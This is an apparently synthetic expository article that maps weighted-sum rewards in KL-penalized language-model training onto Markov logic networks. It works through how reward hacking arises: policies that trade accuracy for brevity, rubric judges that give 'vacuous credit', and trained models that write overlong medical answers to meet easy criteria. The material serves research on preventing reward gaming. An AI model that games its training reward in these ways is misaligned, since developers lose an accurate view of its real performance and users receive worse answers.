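# Markov logic weights and the gaming of weighted-sum rewards

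## Markov logic networks and weighted-sum rewards

A Markov logic network (MLN) is a set of logical rules, each with a numerical weight. Together the rules and weights give a probability to every possible state of affairs. A state is more probable the more often it satisfies the rules, and rules with larger weights count for more. Richardson and Domingos (2006) proposed the formalism in *Markov logic networks* to combine first-order logic, which expresses general rules about objects and their relations, with probability, which allows for exceptions.

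Developers who train a language model on several objectives at once, such as correctness and brevity, usually use a weighted-sum reward. They score each response on each objective, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Training then makes responses with a high total more likely.

In both Markov logic networks (MLNs) and weighted-sum rewards, someone lists several things that ought to hold, gives each a number for its importance, and lets a sum determine the balance between them. That balance may be one nobody intended. For example, a model that should be correct and brief can end up brief and wrong. The mathematics of what a weight does is exact for MLNs, but how much of it carries over to reward training is an open question. This comparison does not appear to have been published, so its steps need to be derived and then checked against training experiments.

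### A network on three people

In a small example, the domain, which is the set of objects that the rules range over, consists of three people, Anna, Bob and Chris, so its size n is 3. The predicates Smokes(x), Cancer(x) and Friends(x, y) describe them. Filling in names gives basic statements that are true or false, such as Smokes(Anna) or Friends(Anna, Bob). There are 3 statements about smoking, 3 about cancer and 9 about friendship, because friendship applies to ordered pairs, including self-pairs such as Friends(Anna, Anna). A world assigns true or false to each of the 15 statements, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible worlds.

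Two of the example rules from Richardson and Domingos are enough to work with:

- Smoking causes cancer: Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x), weight 1.5.
- Friends either both smoke or both abstain: Friends(x, y) ⇒ (Smokes(x) ⇔ Smokes(y)), weight 1.1.

(They split the friendship rule into two clauses of weight 1.1 each. A mismatched pair of friends breaks exactly one of the clauses, so a single rule of weight 1.1 gives the same probabilities.)

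Both rules have plenty of exceptions in real life. A purely logical system would have to drop them for that reason, while an MLN keeps them as tendencies. A grounding is a rule with particular names in place of its variables, so that it is simply true or false in a given world. Over three people the smoking rule has 3 groundings and the friendship rule has 9. The count of a rule in a world is the number of its groundings that are true there. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a non-smoker satisfies the smoking rule automatically. The probability of a world is then

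P(world) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢ · countᵢ(world)) / Z

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all 32,768 worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is the same for every world and cancels in any comparison between two of them.

Suppose that Anna and Bob are the only two people who are friends. Anna smokes and has cancer. Chris does not smoke and is healthy. In the table, only Bob's smoking and health vary.

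| Bob | Smoking rule, count | Friendship rule, count | Weighted sum | Probability relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, no cancer | 2 | 9 | 12.9 | 1 |
| Smokes, has cancer | 3 | 9 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| Does not smoke, no cancer | 3 | 7 | 12.2 | 0.5 |

The only difference between the first row and the second is that one broken grounding becomes true, which raises the sum by 1.5 and multiplies the probability by e^1.5, about 4.5. In general, when all else is equal, k more violations of a rule with weight w divide a world's probability by e^(wk). Richardson and Domingos give the example of a rule that friendless people smoke, with weight 2.3. A world with k friendless non-smokers is e^(2.3k) times less probable than a world where every friendless person smokes, which is roughly a factor of ten per person.

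The last row repairs the same violation by having Bob not smoke. That adds 1.5 for the smoking rule but subtracts 2.2 because it breaks the friendship rule twice, once for Anna and Bob and once for Bob and Anna. The world becomes half as probable, even though it now fully satisfies the rule with the larger weight. Richardson and Domingos caution that a weight is the log odds between a world where the rule is true and one where it is false only if the truth of the other rules can stay the same, which is usually not possible when rules share statements. They advise writing down the probability with which each rule should hold and fitting all the weights to those probabilities together.

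Raising a rule's weight makes exceptions to it rarer. The smallest example has one object, two predicates R and S, and the single rule R(x) ⇒ S(x) with weight w. Of the four possible worlds, only the one where R is true and S is false breaks the rule. Its probability is 1/(3e^w + 1), and each of the other three has probability e^w/(3e^w + 1). The probability of S given R is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 50% at weight 0, 82% at weight 1.5 and 99.3% at weight 5. It approaches 100% only as w goes to infinity, where the soft rule becomes an ordinary logical implication.

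Richardson and Domingos proved a general version of this for any set of rules that some world can satisfy in full. Give every rule the same weight w and suppose there are K groundings in total. A world that satisfies all of them has probability e^(Kw)/Z, while any other world has at most e^((K−1)w)/Z and so is at least e^w times less probable. As w approaches infinity, all the probability goes to the fully satisfying worlds, divided equally among them, so a rule with infinite weight is a hard constraint. The theorem does not rank the rules, and it applies only when they are compatible. With finite weights, an MLN can also use rules that contradict one another, as did the 96 rules about a university department that Richardson and Domingos gathered from four volunteers.

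### Rewards that add up several objectives

Reward training starts with a language model that can already write responses. The model's policy is its probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The model writes a response, a program or a second model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A component reward is the score for one objective. For example, a response to a mathematics problem can receive one component reward for correctness, based on whether its final answer matches the known answer, and another for brevity, based on its length.

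With several component rewards there is in general no policy that does best on all of them at once. Developers mostly get around this by scalarisation, which *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls "the dominant practical workaround". For a prompt x and a response y, the training reward is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x, y)

with rᵢ the component rewards and wᵢ their weights. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OrderGrad*, tried a simple case on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the reward fell by 0.2 times the response's length as a fraction of 3,072 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Adding 0.2 to every score changes no comparison and turns the length penalty into a bonus for brevity:

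R = 1 × correctness + 0.2 × brevity

Correctness is 1 or 0, and brevity ranges from 0 for a response of 3,072 tokens to nearly 1 for a very short one. A correct response at full length scores 1.0, and a very short wrong response scores just under 0.2. Every correct response therefore scores more than 0.8 higher than every wrong one. Even with this margin, Parmas and colleagues report poor performance and collapsed output when they trained on this reward with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

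The standard recipe also has a brake. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Training then aims to maximise

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own responses of log(policy probability / reference probability), and β sets the strength of the charge. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model incurs a charge of β · log 10, about 2.3β, each time it comes up. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) states the objective for any number of component rewards, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one, and allows other measures of distance in place of KL. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*,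 describe the KL penalty as the standard structural limit on reward hacking, because a learned scorer grows less reliable as the policy drifts from the reference model. The penalty is also what ties this kind of training to Markov logic, since the best policy under it has the same exponential form as the MLN formula.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that most studies of training on several objectives reduce the rewards to one number, through fixed weights or variants such as weights that change during training. *MINT* (2026) also finds that most approaches use a weighted sum, and notes a recurring complaint that one objective can improve while another gets worse. The recipes that other developers publish support these findings, which is useful evidence because papers that propose a replacement have some reason to present the weighted sum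 as the default.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) gives plus or minus 1 for correctness, plus or minus 0.3 for format and plus or minus 0.1 for length, then adds a weighted term for consistent answers. Without that last term, a correct response with the wrong format and length scores 0.6 and a wrong response with the right format and length scores −0.6, so correctness again outweighs the other two combined. In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call software tools using a correctness score between −3 and 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. A plain sum of those two scores is already weighted, because widening a score's range affects the sum in the same way as increasing its weight. Shen and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a length reward with an explicit weight, and warn that too large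 a weight on such an auxiliary term can displace the primary objective.

The number of components can be much larger. The reward in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), for a model that transcribes pages, has 34 components, each a score or a penalty between 0 and 1 with its own weight. A check on length multiplies some of the scores, so the reward is not a pure weighted sum. The developers use a length penalty for outputs that are too long but not for short ones, because they saw that penalizing short outputs this way could give an empty output a higher reward than a transcription of half the page.

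### What counts as gaming

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is gaming, or reward hacking, in which the training reward goes up while the intended objective gets worse.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still treats it as the canonical one. Write J_train(π) for the average training reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) for its average score on the true objective. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

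J_train(π) < J_train(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The training reward and the true objective rank the policies π and π′ in opposite order. Gaming occurs when training moves the model from π to π′.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a reward that is a sum over rooms. If each room is truly worth 1, a training reward that leaves out the kitchen is harmless, because it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. A training reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much. A training reward that includes every room can also be hackable if its proportions are wrong. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a training reward of 1 for each is still safe. But if the kitchen is truly worth 3, that training reward wrongly ranks cleaning the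 attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Examples as benign as the first are rare once policies can be random. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. The argument is easiest for policies that can choose a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. If neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Mixing those two in different proportions gives a range of policies from worst to best. Any third policy matches one of these mixtures on training reward and one on true reward. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. The two mixtures must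 therefore be the same for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

A language model that samples its words is a stochastic policy, so almost any weighted sum that departs from the true objective is hackable in this sense. But the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exist, and Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" for that reason. Training may never come near the pair, and they say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with low training reward and high true value counts as evidence of hackability, though training is unlikely to find such a policy and its existence is mostly harmless.

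The reward for correctness and brevity shows how easily a reversal arises. Suppose the developer wants accuracy first, with brevity to decide only between equally accurate policies. Policy A answers 70% of problems correctly at an average of 80% of the maximum length, and its average reward is 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.74. Policy B answers 60% correctly at 5% of the maximum length and earns 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.79. Training that moves from A to B has gamed the reward, although every single correct response outscores every single wrong one. A weight of 0.2 lets a policy give up as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy for brevity. (A developer who is happy with that exchange has nothing to complain of, because then the weighted sum is the true objective.)

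Giving correctness a heavier weight may not fix this, because Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. The number of groundings also grows with the domain while the weights stay the same. With three people, the smoking rule has 3 groundings and the friendship rule has 9; with a hundred people, they have 100 and 10,000. We therefore need to know whether a rule can be weighted heavily enough that no amount of success on the lesser rules makes up for breaking it, and whether the weights still match the intended priorities when the rules range over a large domain.

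## Translating a weighted-sum reward into a Markov logic network

Both questions depend on how a weight affects the trained policy. Under the standard recipe, which includes a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy is given by the MLN formula with every weight divided by β and the reference model as the base distribution.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model, and R(y) for its weighted sum. Training aims to maximise

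J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible responses. Now consider the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for R(y) in the objective makes the reference model cancel:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

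The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so π* is the single best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for language-model agents. The result is much older than language models, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) recounts. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in 2005 and 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

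*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same policy by calculus, which shows where the exponential comes from. At the optimum, R(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. If one response had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability to it would raise the objective. So if one response scores β more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e.

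Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. With a weighted sum, the evidence is a product with one factor, exp(wᵢrᵢ(y)/β), for each component reward. If correctness is the only component, with weight 1, and β is 1, prior odds of 30 to 70 in favour of a correct answer become about 82 to 70, and accuracy rises from 30% to 54%.

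This reading also explains why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective includes no term for preserving the original model's variety. They also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the target, and Markov logic is relevant only to the choice of target.

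In experiments, reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which Korbak and colleagues admitted their account did not explain. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) later proved that the gain in reward at the optimum is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences between the policy and the reference model in both directions. When rewards are normally distributed, this reduces to the square-root law.

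### Matching the parts

With the weighted sum written out, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Σᵢ (wᵢ/β) · rᵢ(y)) / Z

and the MLN formula is P(world) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢ · countᵢ(world)) / Z. The parts correspond as follows.

| Markov logic network | Reward training with a KL penalty |
|---|---|
| World | Response |
| Facts already known | Prompt |
| Count of rule i | Component reward rᵢ |
| Weight of rule i | wᵢ/β |
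| All worlds equally probable when the weights are 0 | Reference model |
| Most probable world | Highest-scoring response, as β approaches 0 |

Both formulas are established results. The pairing follows from them without extra assumptions, though it is not a published finding. Both formulas belong to the exponential families that Dymetman describes, in which a base distribution is multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features and then normalised.

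Four of the rows need explanation. A count is a whole number, but a component reward can be any number, such as a brevity score of 0.37. The difference doesn't matter because MLNs are a special case of log-linear models, and Richardson and Domingos note that the features of a log-linear model can be any real-valued function.

The row for weights matters most in practice. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive factor leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratio wᵢ/β affects it. Reward weights reported without β are therefore incomplete. For example, a weight of 1 on correctness multiplies the odds of a correct response by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

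An MLN has no built-in starting point like the reference model, but the reference model can be added to the network as a set of extra rules. Richardson and Domingos proved that an MLN can represent any probability distribution over finitely many worlds, by writing one rule for each complete world and using the logarithm of that world's probability as the weight. Nobody chose the weights of these extra rules, which come from the model's earlier training. The developer's own weights are added on top.

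An MLN can also give the probability of unknown facts when others are known, so the prompt can be treated as the known facts. Lowd and Domingos (2007), in *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, fit weights in this conditional form, where Z is a sum over the unknown facts only.

### An example with four kinds of response

Suppose a response to a problem is either correct or wrong and either brief or long, and the reward is 1 for correctness plus 0.5 for brevity. The reference model is correct 30% of the time, and most of its correct responses are long. The table applies the formula for three values of β.

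| Response | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1.5 | 2% | 5.5% | 32.7% | 91.4% |
| Correct and long | 1 | 28% | 47.1% | 61.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong and brief | 0.5 | 10% | 10.2% | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 60% | 37.1% | 2.4% | under 0.001% |
| *All correct* | | 30% | 52.7% | 94.6% | 99.98% |
| *All brief* | | 12% | 15.8% | 35.7% | 91.4% |

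The β = 1 column is calculated by multiplying 0.02 by e^1.5, 0.28 by e^1, 0.10 by e^0.5 and 0.60 by 1, then dividing each product by their total, 1.616. Accuracy rises to about 53%, while brevity rises only from 12% to about 16%. The response with the highest reward still has a probability of only 5.5%, compared with 46% in an MLN with the same two weights and no reference model.

The reference model also determines how small β must be before the best response dominates. A wrong and long response starts out 30 times as likely as a correct and brief one but scores 1.5 less, so the correct and brief response becomes more likely once e^(1.5/β) exceeds 30, which happens when β falls below 0.44. A correct and long response starts out 14 times as likely and scores only 0.5 less, so β must fall below 0.19 before the correct and brief response is more likely. Between these values, the correct and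 brief response is more likely than a wrong and long one, but most correct answers are still long.

As β approaches 0, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response. This is like asking an MLN for its most probable world instead of a sample, which Richardson and Domingos treat as a search for the assignment with the largest total weight of satisfied rules. The cases differ in two ways. First, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the limit as plain reward maximisation among the responses that the reference model can produce, so no weight can bring in a response whose reference probability is zero. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) similarly observe that one training method with a target of this form can only keep or reweight kinds of behaviour already present in the reference model. Second,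 responses that tie for the highest reward keep their proportions from the reference model, whereas the worlds that satisfy every rule of an MLN with infinite weights are equally probable.

Lowering β has the same effect as multiplying every rule weight by a common factor. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used this to change β without retraining. To get the best policy for β/k, they divide the trained policy by the reference model, raise the result to the power k, multiply by the reference model and normalise. They approximated this one token at a time on a 7-billion-parameter model and asked it how to make a fake credit card. The reference model (k = 0) gave instructions. At k = 1 the model advised strongly against the idea, and at k = 10 its warning began to lose coherence.

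### What raising one weight does to the other objectives

The formula also gives the effect of changing a single weight. Write θⱼ for wⱼ/β, the rule weight of component j. When θⱼ rises slightly, the probability of each response changes at the rate

π*(y) · (rⱼ(y) − average of rⱼ)

so responses that score above average on component j gain probability, and the rest lose it. Multiplying by another component rᵢ and summing over responses gives the rate at which the average of rᵢ changes:

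average of (rᵢ · rⱼ) − (average of rᵢ) · (average of rⱼ) = Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

This is the covariance of the two components under the current policy. It is positive when responses that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The rate per unit of the raw weight wⱼ is the covariance divided by β. The result is standard for MLNs. Lowd and Domingos use it to fit weights to data, since the second derivatives they need are the negative covariances of the rule counts.

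In the example, 30% of the reference model's responses are correct, 12% are brief and 2% are both. The covariance between correctness and brevity is 0.02 − 0.30 × 0.12 = −0.016, so a small reward for brevity lowers accuracy. With β = 1 and a weight of 1 on correctness, accuracy falls from 53.8% with no weight on brevity to 52.7% at a weight of 0.5, 46.5% at 2 and 36.4% at 5.

No choice of the two weights removes this conflict. The odds ratio between correctness and brevity is the probability of correct and brief times that of wrong and long, divided by the product of the other two probabilities. It is 0.43 under the reference model and every policy in the table, because each weight appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels. In Markov logic terms, the reference model contains a rule against being both correct and brief, with a weight of log 0.43, or about −0.85.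 Adding separate rewards for correctness and brevity does not change this rule. A brevity bonus given only to correct responses does change it, and the covariance of that bonus with correctness starts at +0.014.

A component's score can also fall even though its weight is positive. Lowering β raises both rule weights together, so brevity initially changes at the rate −0.016 + w × 0.1056, where w and 0.1056 are brevity's weight and variance. This rate is negative for any w below about 0.15. At a weight of 0.1, the share of brief responses falls from 12% to 9.8% as β goes down to a third, and it returns to 12% only when β is about 0.16. One objective can therefore improve at another's expense, the complaint recorded in *MINT*, even when the algorithm works perfectly and every score is accurate.

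The covariance of a component with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so raising a weight cannot lower the average of its own component. But a component that hardly varies under the current policy hardly responds to its weight. In an MLN for matching citations of the same paper, Lowd and Domingos found that the largest variance of a rule's count was over 600,000 times the smallest.

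Estimating these covariances from samples requires treating each prompt separately, because each has its own Z in the formula. Suppose that the model is correct 90% of the time and brief 50% of the time on an easy problem, compared with 30% and 10% on a hard one, and that the covariance is −0.016 within each problem. Pooling the responses to both gives a covariance of +0.044, because answers to the easy problem are more often correct and more often brief. Rewarding brevity will lower accuracy on both problems, but someone who looked only at the pooled covariance would expect it to raise accuracy.

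### When the true objective falls

The same derivation works for any quantity that depends on the response, including one that the reward leaves out. Let V be the true objective. As 1/β rises, the average of V changes at the rate Cov(V, R), while the average of the training reward R changes at the rate Var(R), so it never falls. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states, in a similar setting, that the training reward climbs while the true value stalls or falls when the reward has positive variance and its covariance with the true value is zero or negative. This outcome is gaming as defined earlier. Similarly, raising the weight on a single component lowers the average of V when V has a negative covariance with that component.

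The covariance depends on the current policy, so its sign can change as the policy changes. In a harder problem, the reward gives correctness a weight of 1 and brevity, format and tone 0.5 each. The reference model writes a correct but long and untidy answer 30% of the time, which scores 1. It writes a short, tidy and wrong answer 10% of the time, which scores 1.5, and a wrong answer that fails every check 60% of the time, which scores 0. Every check is accurate, and only correctness truly matters.

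| β | Correct | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 47% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 1.49 |

As β falls, a response gains probability as long as it scores above the policy's average. A correct answer scores 1, so accuracy rises until the average reward reaches 1, at β = 0.6, and then falls. A developer who tried only β = 1 would therefore see accuracy improve and conclude that the reward works. At first, correct answers mostly replace the ones that fail every check. Once the failing answers are scarce, tidy wrong answers replace the correct ones.

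Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the shape of this curve in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, for a family of methods that includes the exponential formula. They prove that the average true value either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true value, but boundedness is not enough. Suppose the training reward is a response's rank among the reference model's responses, from 0 to 1, and the true value is 1 for the top 0.3% of responses, 0 from there to the top 3%, 1 from there to the top 30%, and 0 for the rest. The average true value is 27% under the reference model, 72% at β = 0.1, 31% at β = 0.01 and 95% at β = 0.001, so it rises, falls and rises again as β decreases. For the exponential formula,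 the theorem holds if the true value changes direction at most once as the training reward rises. Without knowing that this condition is met, a developer who sees the average true value peak and begin to fall cannot conclude that it will keep falling.

The covariance rule gives a rate of change at one point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a version for the total change between the reference model and the best policy:

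change in the average of V = Cov(V, exp(R/β) / average of exp(R/β))

with the covariance and the average both taken under the reference model. A developer can therefore sample responses from the reference model, score them on V and R, and predict before any training whether the best policy will have gained or lost on V. In their experiments the related estimate for the training reward itself usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt. It takes more samples when β is small, because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average. In the first example, the 2% of responses that are correct and brief make up 91% of that average at β = 0.1.

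### Where the match holds

The match is exact only if training reaches the optimal policy. Fan notes that widely used algorithms such as GRPO optimise stand-ins for the objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that GRPO and two other common methods fell well short of the optimum at every KL divergence they tested.

The model must also be able to represent the best policy, π*, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it may not be able to. A language model writes one token at a time, so to follow π* exactly it would need the right probability for each next token. Khalaf and colleagues show that this involves a sum over every possible continuation. In effect, the model's probabilities would have to reflect, from the opening words, how likely each next token is to lead to a correct answer. MLNs have a similar difficulty because their Z is a sum over all worlds, so Richardson and Domingos approximate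 probabilities by sampling.

The translation requires the reward, the reference model and β to stay fixed. If a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model and trains again with the same reward and β, the new optimum is the original reference model times exp(2R/β). Every rule weight has doubled, although the reward weights and β in the configuration file have not changed. Ten such rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, which in the first example means going from 5.5% correct and brief to 91%. The exponential form also depends on using KL to measure distance, and other measures generally lead to other formulas.

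The formula describes only the end point of training, so the match does not cover the steps before it. Two components with the same effect on the best policy may take very different numbers of steps to learn, and a run that stops early can end with a balance that differs from the one implied by the weights.

The formula also takes every score as given, so it does not account for errors in the checks. How much an error matters depends on its form. Suppose a pass-or-fail check accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, regardless of which answers they are, and the reference model is right 30% of the time. As β approaches 0, the policy becomes the reference model restricted to answers that pass. Of those, 89% are correct, which is well above the original 30% but below the 100% that a check without errors would give.

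A graded score that is too generous to a few rare responses is more dangerous. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from training on a faulty score depends on the exponential of the error divided by β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training reaches the exponential formula and works through a case where good responses deserve 0 and get 0, while bad ones deserve −1 and get a positive score. If bad responses make up 0.1% of the reference model's output and get a score of 1, the average squared error is only 0.004, but the formula gives them a probability of 0.3% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. A developer who checked the scores of 500 responses from the reference model would more likely than not see no bad ones.

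## Rules that can be satisfied without serving their purpose

Developers increasingly produce component rewards by writing rules in plain language and having a second language model check each response against them. Such a reward closely resembles a Markov logic network. Whether it works depends on how responses satisfy the rules, because there is often an easier way than the one the developer intended.

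### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI chat models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. They started from propositions, true-or-false statements about a response such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". Rules then rank combinations of propositions for each kind of request. If a user asks for criminal advice, the best response apologises briefly and declines, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a response with the forbidden content ranks last. If the request is harmless, the best response complies and a refusal ranks low.

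A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. These probabilities, plus those of five overall classes from "ideal" to "disallowed", make up between 18 and 23 features φᵢ, depending on the kind of request. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness. In Markov logic terms, each proposition is a grounding whose truth value the grader has softened into a probability, and helpfulness is one more feature with weight 1.

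To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts: one ideal, two flawed and one with disallowed content. They then minimised a hinge loss, which for each pair of responses is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The hinge loss for a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least 1, so it sets only an order and a minimum lead. Fitting an MLN to data is different, because the weights have to reproduce how often each rule holds. How strongly the trained model prefers the better response still depends on β. Fitting with the hinge loss took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per kind of request were enough.

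Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The rule-trained model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. The corresponding figures were 100% and 84.7% for a model trained on human safety rankings, and 93.6% and 98.1% for one trained only to be helpful. The rule-trained model was therefore slightly less safe than the model trained on human rankings, but made far fewer needless refusals.

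### Rubric rewards

This approach suits refusals because a few propositions describe them well. For open-ended questions, developers now write a rubric, which is a weighted checklist for a single prompt. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) generates rubrics with a prompt that sorts criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, and puts conciseness under Optional when it is relevant.

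Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and compared its training judge with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward climbed while the panel's scores levelled off. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria at each checkpoint that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The errors fell into three groups of similar size: crediting a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, treating implied content as stated, and accepting content on roughly the right topic.

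Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this kind of error in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training and had a model delete the content that the criterion required, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When generic statements were deleted instead, 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit remained. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge gave credit for a remark that guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon call this "Vacuous Credit", but it is a judging error, because the judge marks a false criterion as true.

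Their remedy scores each criterion three times, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there and whether evidence supports it, and uses the lowest score. The full method also revises the rubric and its weights during training. It beat ordinary rubric training by 6 to 20 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, and by 1 to 4 points on three other medical tests. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points on one test and 2.6 on another, or about half and four-fifths, respectively, of the method's gain over ordinary rubric training. Each configuration was trained only once, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

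Even with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when the panel had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content.

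Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. In its medical experiment, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness, measured on physicians' criteria held out from training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

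The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
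| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the criteria combine recovers some of the lost appropriateness, but less than 40% even in the best version. Changing the weights or the length limit does not help. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. The paper does not explain this difference.

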